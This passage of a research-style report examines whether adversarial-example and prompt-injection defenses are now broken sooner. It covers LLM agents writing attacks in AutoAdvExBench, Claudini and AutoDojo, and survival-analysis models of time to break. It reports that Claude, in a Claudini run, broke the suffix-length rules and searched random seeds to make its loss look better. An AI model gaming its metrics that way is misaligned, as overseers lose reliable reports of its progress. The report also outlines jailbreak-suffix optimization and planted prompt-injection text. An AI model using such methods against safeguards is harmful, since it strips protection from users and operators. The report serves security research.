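None of these tools helps much with getting a defense to run. To build a benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 that clearly described a distinct defense and came with code. They could reproduce only 46. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of manual effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. For many defenses, an expert could spend longer trying to start the program than Carlini spent breaking the honeypot defense. This difficulty probably keeps old defenses from being re-examined, however weak they are.

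### Language models against image defenses

In July 2023 Carlini published *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, which broke a defense presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy two months earlier. The language model GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, but Carlini still had to recognize the weakness, plan the attack and give the model instructions. He found that it sometimes produced working code faster than he could have.

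AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model can do all the work of breaking a defense. The model receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within the usual limits. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers have several. Carlini, Rando and colleagues added 24 more from a self-study course, which implement published defenses as simply as possible.

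An attack counts as a success if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unaltered images. This is a looser standard than a break. If a model gets 90% of ordinary images right and its designers claim only 40% under attack, an attack that lowers accuracy to 40% counts as a success even though it confirms their claim. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn against treating a success as definitive evidence against the original method, since they may have used poor settings or simplified versions.

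The ICML version of Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports 37% for real-world code and 87% for the exercises, compared with 21% and 75% in the preprint.

| Attacker | Real-world code | Exercises | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% | Both versions |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% | Preprint |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% | ICML version |
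| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% | ICML version |

The preprint's two figures come from different models, so no single attacker achieved both. The ICML figures are for a group of agents, which has more chances to succeed than any one agent. For real-world code, the fairest comparison is between the best single-model results, which rose from 21% to 30%.

In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world implementations running in the required form, found a gradient for 22, carried out a useful single step for 13, and completed the attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first task. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version does not contain. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31%.

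The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. A complete run took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics card, apparently for all 75 defenses, which would be 19 to 45 minutes each. At that price, somebody could afford to test every new defense on the day it appears, even if most attempts fail, and the waiting time would no longer depend on an expert taking an interest.

Some of the 51 defenses already had published breaks, which may have been in the models' training data. But giving a model the earlier attack paper hardly changed its success rate. The models seem to have been unable to use the published breaks, so memorization probably did not inflate the results by much.

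The published scores come from models that are now old. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's page of detailed results, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the latest model in the ICML abstract is Claude Opus 4. Current models would probably do better, although old software could still limit their scores.

### Claudini

*Claudini* (2026), first published in March 2026, gives AI agents a different task. They write general attack programs for language models instead of attacking one defense at a time. The programs look for a short string of text, or suffix, that makes the model produce a chosen answer t₁, t₂, … when an attacker adds it to a request. They do this by minimizing

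L(s) = −Σᵢ log p( tᵢ | request, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ )

where s is the suffix and p is the probability the model gives to the next piece of the answer. An agent reads the code and results of 33 earlier methods, writes a new variant, tests it with a fixed amount of computation and starts again.

A later revision reports that the best resulting attack succeeded on 80% of held-out harmful questions against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model from OpenAI that filters harmful content, while the best earlier method succeeded on 48%. Another set of attacks, which the agents had developed on unrelated models, had a 100% success rate against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. But Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign in October 2025, so *Claudini* did not shorten its recorded lifetime.

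The agents mostly recombined earlier methods and adjusted their settings. Their few new ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck. They built new attacks from parts of the shared library, which already saved people from rewriting standard ones, and they depended on it heavily. When they started with only one earlier method, the best loss on a test problem rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5, even though both could still use the internet.

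Some of Claude's apparent progress was cheating. Late in one run, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched through random seeds for lucky results. The reported loss fell sharply, but the changes did not help on held-out targets. The human-written attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" also exceeded its limit at first, though by accident. Automated attacks, like human-written ones, need to be checked against their limits, preferably by a separate program that the agent cannot change.

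### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026) automates attacks on prompt-injection defenses. A language model writes malicious text for a review, email or other source that the target will read, and its only feedback is how often the text succeeded. It then reviews its best attempts so far, predicts what kind of defense the target uses and writes a new version. Each target is limited to six rounds.

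Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses against both AutoDojo and a fixed attack from an existing benchmark. The table shows attack success when the defended model was GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The first three are filters that look for suspicious text. The attack partially broke PIGuard on this model but succeeded only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard in a different test with stronger attackers. Six automated rounds can therefore show that a reported 0% is misleading, even if they don't find the worst case.

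Defenses that restrict what the model may do, including DRIFT, generally held up better than filters, because rewording an instruction does not change which actions they allow. But some made the model much less useful. DRIFT, for example, lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points.

PIGuard also let through more attacks when the user asked the model to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page, than when the user specified the whole task (54.2% versus 17.3%). An attacker can write the malicious instruction as another item on such a list.

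*APEX* (2026), published in October, describes a newer defense of the same name, which turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, and of permitted sources for their details, before the model reads any outside text. The paper reports that the original attack and AutoDojo both succeeded 0% of the time on tasks the defense's designers selected. In the same test, AutoDojo raised attack success from 10.75% to 26.25% against CaMeL, an older defense, and from 41% to 86.25% with no defense.

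This evidence for APEX is early and comes from the people who built it. APEX also cannot fully handle requests that let an outside source choose the actions, which are the requests where AutoDojo works best against filters. It is also unclear whether this is the same AutoDojo, because *APEX* credits it to Wang and colleagues instead of Ma and colleagues, though that may be a citation error.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

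Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defense. The claim about tuning still fits the evidence. Attacks designed for a particular defense find weaknesses that AutoAttack misses, and the agents in AutoAdvExBench had to write different code for each defense.

Language models can now do some of the tuning that once required people. They broke most of the exercise versions and over a third of the real-world ones under the benchmark's loose standard. The gap between the two rates suggests messy code was a large part of the difficulty.

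Yet the models in that preprint never managed the hardest part of the tuning, which was repairing a real defense's gradient when it pointed in a useless direction. This was the main skill behind the 2018 breaks. *Claudini* used newer models and calls its method an automated form of adaptive attack, but people chose the answer that its attacks tried to force. Against OpenAI's filter, they chose one that skipped the model's reasoning and declared the request safe. AutoDojo needs less guidance and can infer what kind of defense it faces, but it only rewrites the planted text. Neither result shows an AI system finding a flaw in an unfamiliar defense's design and inventing a new type of attack to exploit it.

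## Whether the time to break has shortened

Breaking a defense takes less expert effort than it did in 2016, but the known cases do not show that defenses are now broken sooner. Most of a defense's lifetime passes before anyone seriously tries to break it, and better tools shorten that time only if they lead to more attempts.

### The known cases by period

The table groups 51 dated cases by when the defense was published. Each defense appears once, at its first known full or partial break, and times are in whole months.

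| Published | Cases | Median | Range | Defenses and their times to break, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | 12 | 3 | 1 to 9 | Oldest and newest detection methods 9 and 1; defensive distillation 8; MagNet 6; seven ICLR 2018 defenses 3 each; guided denoiser 2 |
| 2018 to 2020 | 21 | 9 | 2 to 36 | BaRT 36; thirteen defenses in the 2020 study 2 to 24; two test-time defenses (Shi, Chen) 16 each; honeypot 14; adversarial logit pairing 4; InstaHide 4; Pixel Deflection 3; AmI 2 |
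| 2021 to 2024 | 11 | 10 | 1 to 45 | AAA 45; StruQ 20; Spotlighting 19; prompt sandwiching 12; RPO 11; Protect AI detector 10; TAR 4; "Ensemble everything everywhere" 3; AI-Guardian 2; Sabre 1; circuit breakers 1 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 7 | 3 | 1 to 5 | PromptGuard 5; Data Sentinel 5; Constitutional Classifiers++ 4; MetaSecAlign 3; PIGuard 3; MELON 3; Constitutional Classifiers 1 |

For eleven defenses, including four of the seven in the last row, only the latest possible publication date is known, so their times to break are minimums. For BaRT and the honeypot defense, only the publication year is known, so they appear at the middle of their possible range. The table omits repaired versions of broken defenses and any defense without its own publication date.

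The table includes only known cases where somebody broke a defense and published the result, so it is not a representative sample. One study can also change a whole row. Without the October 2025 study of language-model defenses, the median for 2021 to 2024 would fall from 10 months to 2.5. The kind of defense also changes over time, from only image defenses in the first row to only language-model defenses in the last.

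Some of the times to break in the table are probably too long. In March 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* reported breaking all eight prompt-injection defenses it examined. If any of these defenses are listed in the table with an October 2025 break, their times should be seven months shorter.

### Why the last median is so short

The drop from 10 months to 3 in the last row may not mean that defenses are being broken sooner, because the row includes only defenses broken by October 2026. A defense published in January 2025 and broken by then lasted at most 21 months, and one published in July 2026 at most three. Any that will last four years haven't been broken yet, so they are missing from the row.

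The 2018 to 2020 row would have looked much the same at this stage. In October 2019, 21 months into that period, it would have contained only Pixel Deflection, adversarial logit pairing and AmI, with a median of three months. Later breaks of older defenses raised the median to nine months.

Grouping the same 51 cases by break date removes this cut-off but introduces another. Researchers began publishing defenses around 2014, so a defense broken in 2017 could be at most about three years old, while one broken in 2026 could be up to about twelve. This grouping could therefore hide some real shortening.

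The choice of dates also matters. The next table compares both groupings under two other dating rules. One is based on whether the break came before the defense's conference talk, and the other dates the break from the attack's publication at a reviewed conference.

| Dating rule | 2015 to 2017 | 2018 to 2020 | 2021 to 2024 | 2025 to 2026 | What the cases support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public version to first checkable attack, by publication date | 3 months | 9 months | 10 months | 3 months | Longer times after 2017; the last drop is unreliable |
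| The same interval, by break date | 7 months | 4 months | 3.5 months | 5 months | Little change since 2018 |
| Broken before the conference talk, by publication date | 8 of 10 | 7 of 17 | 1 of 2 | No cases with known dates | No shortening |
| First public version to reviewed attack paper, by publication date | 8 to 18 months | Median of 19 months | Too few dates | Too few dates | No recent comparison possible |

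The third row counts only defenses with a known conference date. The early figures in the last row are for the ICLR 2018 defenses and defensive distillation. For distillation, the end date is the conference publication of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The 19-month figure is the median for the thirteen defenses broken in 2020.

None of the four rules provides good evidence that the time to break has shortened. The first rule would if its last median were reliable, but that median is based on seven cases from a period that has not ended.

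### How to count defenses that are still unbroken

Survival analysis is the usual way to handle cases that have not ended. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. The standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

S(t) = product over all tᵢ ≤ t of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of defenses that last longer than t. Each tᵢ is a time at which at least one defense broke, dᵢ is the number that broke then, and nᵢ is the number that were unbroken and still under observation just before tᵢ. A censored defense counts in nᵢ until its observation ends, but never in dᵢ.

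The table covers eight defenses. Adversarial training had no known break in April 2026, 106 months after Madry and colleagues published it. The Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, had none eight months later, in October.

| Months | Defense | Outcome | Unbroken just before | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Ensemble everything everywhere" | Broken | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 4 | TAR | Broken | 7 | 6/7 | 0.750 |
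| 6 | MagNet | Broken | 6 | 5/6 | 0.625 |
| 8 | Dashed Line Defense | Censored | 5 | None | 0.625 |
| 9 | k-Winners-Take-All | Broken | 4 | 3/4 | 0.469 |
| 24 | Generative classifiers | Broken | 3 | 2/3 | 0.313 |
| 45 | AAA | Broken | 2 | 1/2 | 0.156 |
| 106 | Adversarial training | Censored | 1 | None | 0.156 |

For its first eight months, the Dashed Line Defense makes each break a smaller share of the group. After it drops out, only four defenses remain, so the next break removes a quarter of the surviving share instead of a fifth.

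*Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, defines the median as the time when S(t) first drops to 50%, which gives nine months here. The plain median of the six broken defenses is 7.5 months.

These figures describe only the eight defenses, which were chosen to illustrate the calculation. Replacing the generative classifiers with circuit breakers, which were broken after one month, would lower the median from nine months to six.

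A useful study would list published defenses without regard to whether anyone had broken them, then look for breaks of each one. It would plot the share still unbroken over time, with a separate curve for each publication period. Recent defenses have been observed for the least time, so a single curve would use older defenses to estimate how long recent ones will last, and that estimate would be wrong if attackers had become faster. Studies that test many defenses at once also make the time to break harder to measure, because they show only that a defense could be broken by a certain date.

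### A model from software security

Software security researchers have far more data on a similar question, which is how long it takes for someone to publish code that exploits a known software vulnerability. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) starts with 75,807 vulnerabilities from a public catalog and checks two collections of exploit code for each one.

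Only 3,164 of the 75,807 vulnerabilities had a public exploit. For those, the median time to publication was two days and the mean was 91 days. Across the whole list, only 4.1% had a public exploit within a year, so the Kaplan-Meier curve was still at about 96%, far above the 50% that marks the median. The 3,164 cases alone would wrongly suggest that attackers usually strike within days. A list of broken defenses has the same problem, because it leaves out the defenses that have not been broken.

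Householder and colleagues also tested whether eight features of a vulnerability, including how recently it had been published, affected its chance of getting an exploit. Newer vulnerabilities were slightly more likely to get one. A study of adversarial defenses could use publication year in the same way to test directly whether the time to break has shortened.

Even a large survival study can leave out too many slow cases. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) measured how long software projects take to fix vulnerabilities. They found a median of 34 days and a 20% chance that a vulnerability remained unfixed after 150 days, but they included only the cases fixed within a year, about 62,800 of 97,700.

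If all the excluded cases took longer than a year, the median for the full set would be the time by which 48,850 cases had been fixed. That is about 78% of the included cases, a share reached shortly before day 150, so the median would be roughly four times the published one.

Przymus and colleagues also cite Householder and colleagues' finding that 75% of vulnerabilities have an exploit within 28 days. Given the 4.1% figure, this can only be true of the few vulnerabilities that have an exploit.

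### Reasons to expect shorter times

The tools developed since 2016 automate much of the work of breaking a defense, and an expert may need only a few hours, as Carlini did with the honeypot defense.

Attacks that take less work should also let more people break defenses. In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that researchers were still publishing defenses that "are broken by undergrads". He added that the field had become very good at evaluating defenses correctly when people try hard. If students can break defenses, the pool of potential attackers is much larger than the small group of specialists behind most of the breaks in the table.

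AI agents could further increase the rate at which defenses are broken. Tests by Carlini and colleagues showed that agents are improving at this task, and agents can also attack obscure defenses that no expert would consider worth their time.

Some recent defenses were broken very quickly. Researchers refuted the strongest claim about circuit breakers within a month, and participants in Anthropic's public trial found a universal jailbreak within a week.

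### Reasons to doubt it

But attackers were already breaking defenses quickly by 2018. The seven ICLR 2018 defenses lasted 97 days, and the guided denoiser lasted about two months. Attackers broke all of these before their conference talks, so later attackers had little room to be faster.

Some defenses also lasted for years even though better attack tools were available. BaRT lasted about three years, although Athalye and colleagues had published techniques for attacking randomized defenses the year before it appeared. AAA lasted almost four years.

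How quickly defenses are broken seems to depend more on how many people are willing to attack them than on attackers' skill. In his May 2024 post on Sabre, Carlini estimates that hundreds and perhaps thousands of people could break such defenses. He finds it "wild" that dozens of them are not racing to break papers accepted at the most prestigious conferences. By his own count, he had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. That is about four published defenses a year over the eight years since his attack on distillation.

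He therefore has a standing offer to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such defense before he does. The defense paper's main claim must be about adversarial examples, so malware classifiers and deepfake detectors do not qualify. He asks people not to rush, and says he would probably still buy dinner for someone who produced a good attack after his, as long as it was not a year later.

A leading attacker felt the need to offer a prize, which suggests there was little competition in 2024. But this is one person's impression, and it concerns image defenses. Language-model defenses attract more attention, and companies sometimes pay for that attention. Anthropic's trial removed the usual wait, which may be the main reason for the quick break.

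The literature has also become too large for experts to check by hand. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. The university's continuation of the list added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. A program selects them, so the count is approximate, and many of the papers propose attacks or study something other than defenses.

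If one in ten of the new papers proposes a defense, that would be about 280 defenses in a year. In 2020, four researchers broke thirteen defenses in two months. At that rate, if they did nothing else, they could break 78 a year, or little more than a quarter of the new defenses.

### Attempts and successes

A simple model separates how often people try from how often they succeed:

break rate = λ · q

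Here λ is the number of serious attempts on a defense per year, and q is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts come at random times and both numbers stay constant, the chance that a defense remains unbroken after t years is

S(t) = exp(−λ · q · t)

and the median time to break is 0.69 / (λ · q) years. The model ignores working time, which is reasonable when an attack takes hours and the wait takes months.

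| Situation | λ, attempts per year | q, chance of success | Break rate per year | Median time to break | Average failed attempts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many unskilled attackers | 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 17 months | 3 |
| Few skilled attackers | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 17 months | 0 |

The times to break depend only on the product of λ and q, so no list of publication and break dates, however long, could show which of the two situations produced it. A fall in the median from 17 months to 8 could likewise mean that attackers had become better or that there were more of them.

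Records of failed attempts would distinguish the two situations, since the first produces three failures for every break and the second produces none, but researchers rarely publish failures.

Batch studies give a rough estimate of q, the chance that a serious attempt breaks a defense. Attackers at least partly broke seven of nine ICLR 2018 defenses, so q was about 78% for these experts. If later tools had raised q to 100% and the number of serious attempts had stayed the same, the average time to break would have fallen by only 22%. A much larger drop would require a greater number of serious attempts. Tools can increase that number too, by making competent attackers of people who would have failed in 2018.

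The model is too simple because it treats each attempt as an independent chance of a break. A defense that has survived ten good attacks is probably stronger than one nobody has attacked. In a group of weak and strong defenses, the weak ones tend to break first, so the break rate falls over time even if attackers work just as hard. Adversarial training would have a q close to zero for a full break, so more attempts would hardly shorten the time it lasts.

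AI agents could abruptly raise the break rate, λ. Suppose agents were run against every new defense on the day it appeared and broke 37%, their best success rate on real-world code in the tests by Carlini and colleagues. If the rest broke at the old rate of 0.5 per year, the median time to break would fall from 17 months to between five and six. However, nobody is known to test new defenses this way, and 37% is too high because the benchmark's standard for success is looser than the standard for a break.

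### Better tools could make published defenses last longer

But if designers ran the same agents before publication, they would discard or repair many of the weakest defenses, and those quick breaks would never appear in any list.

Better testing before publication can raise the median time to break even if attackers are no slower and no individual defense is stronger. Suppose researchers design 100 defenses, of which 80 would break three months after publication and 20 after 24 months. If they publish all 100, the median is three months. If a better test first removes 70 of the weak ones, they publish 10 weak defenses and 20 strong ones, and the median is 24 months.

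*Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least withstand attacks developed by AI agents, and that a robustness claim is not credible if the defense fails this test. If designers test their defenses this way before publishing them, longer times to break could be a sign of better attack tools.

There is little evidence that, up to 2024, testing before publication kept out even obviously weak defenses. Most designers in the 2020 study had attacked their own defenses, but too weakly. In 2024 Carlini described a defense accepted at the previous year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by 2.5, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom could replace any image with any other, so the reviewers could have rejected the claim without running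 an attack.
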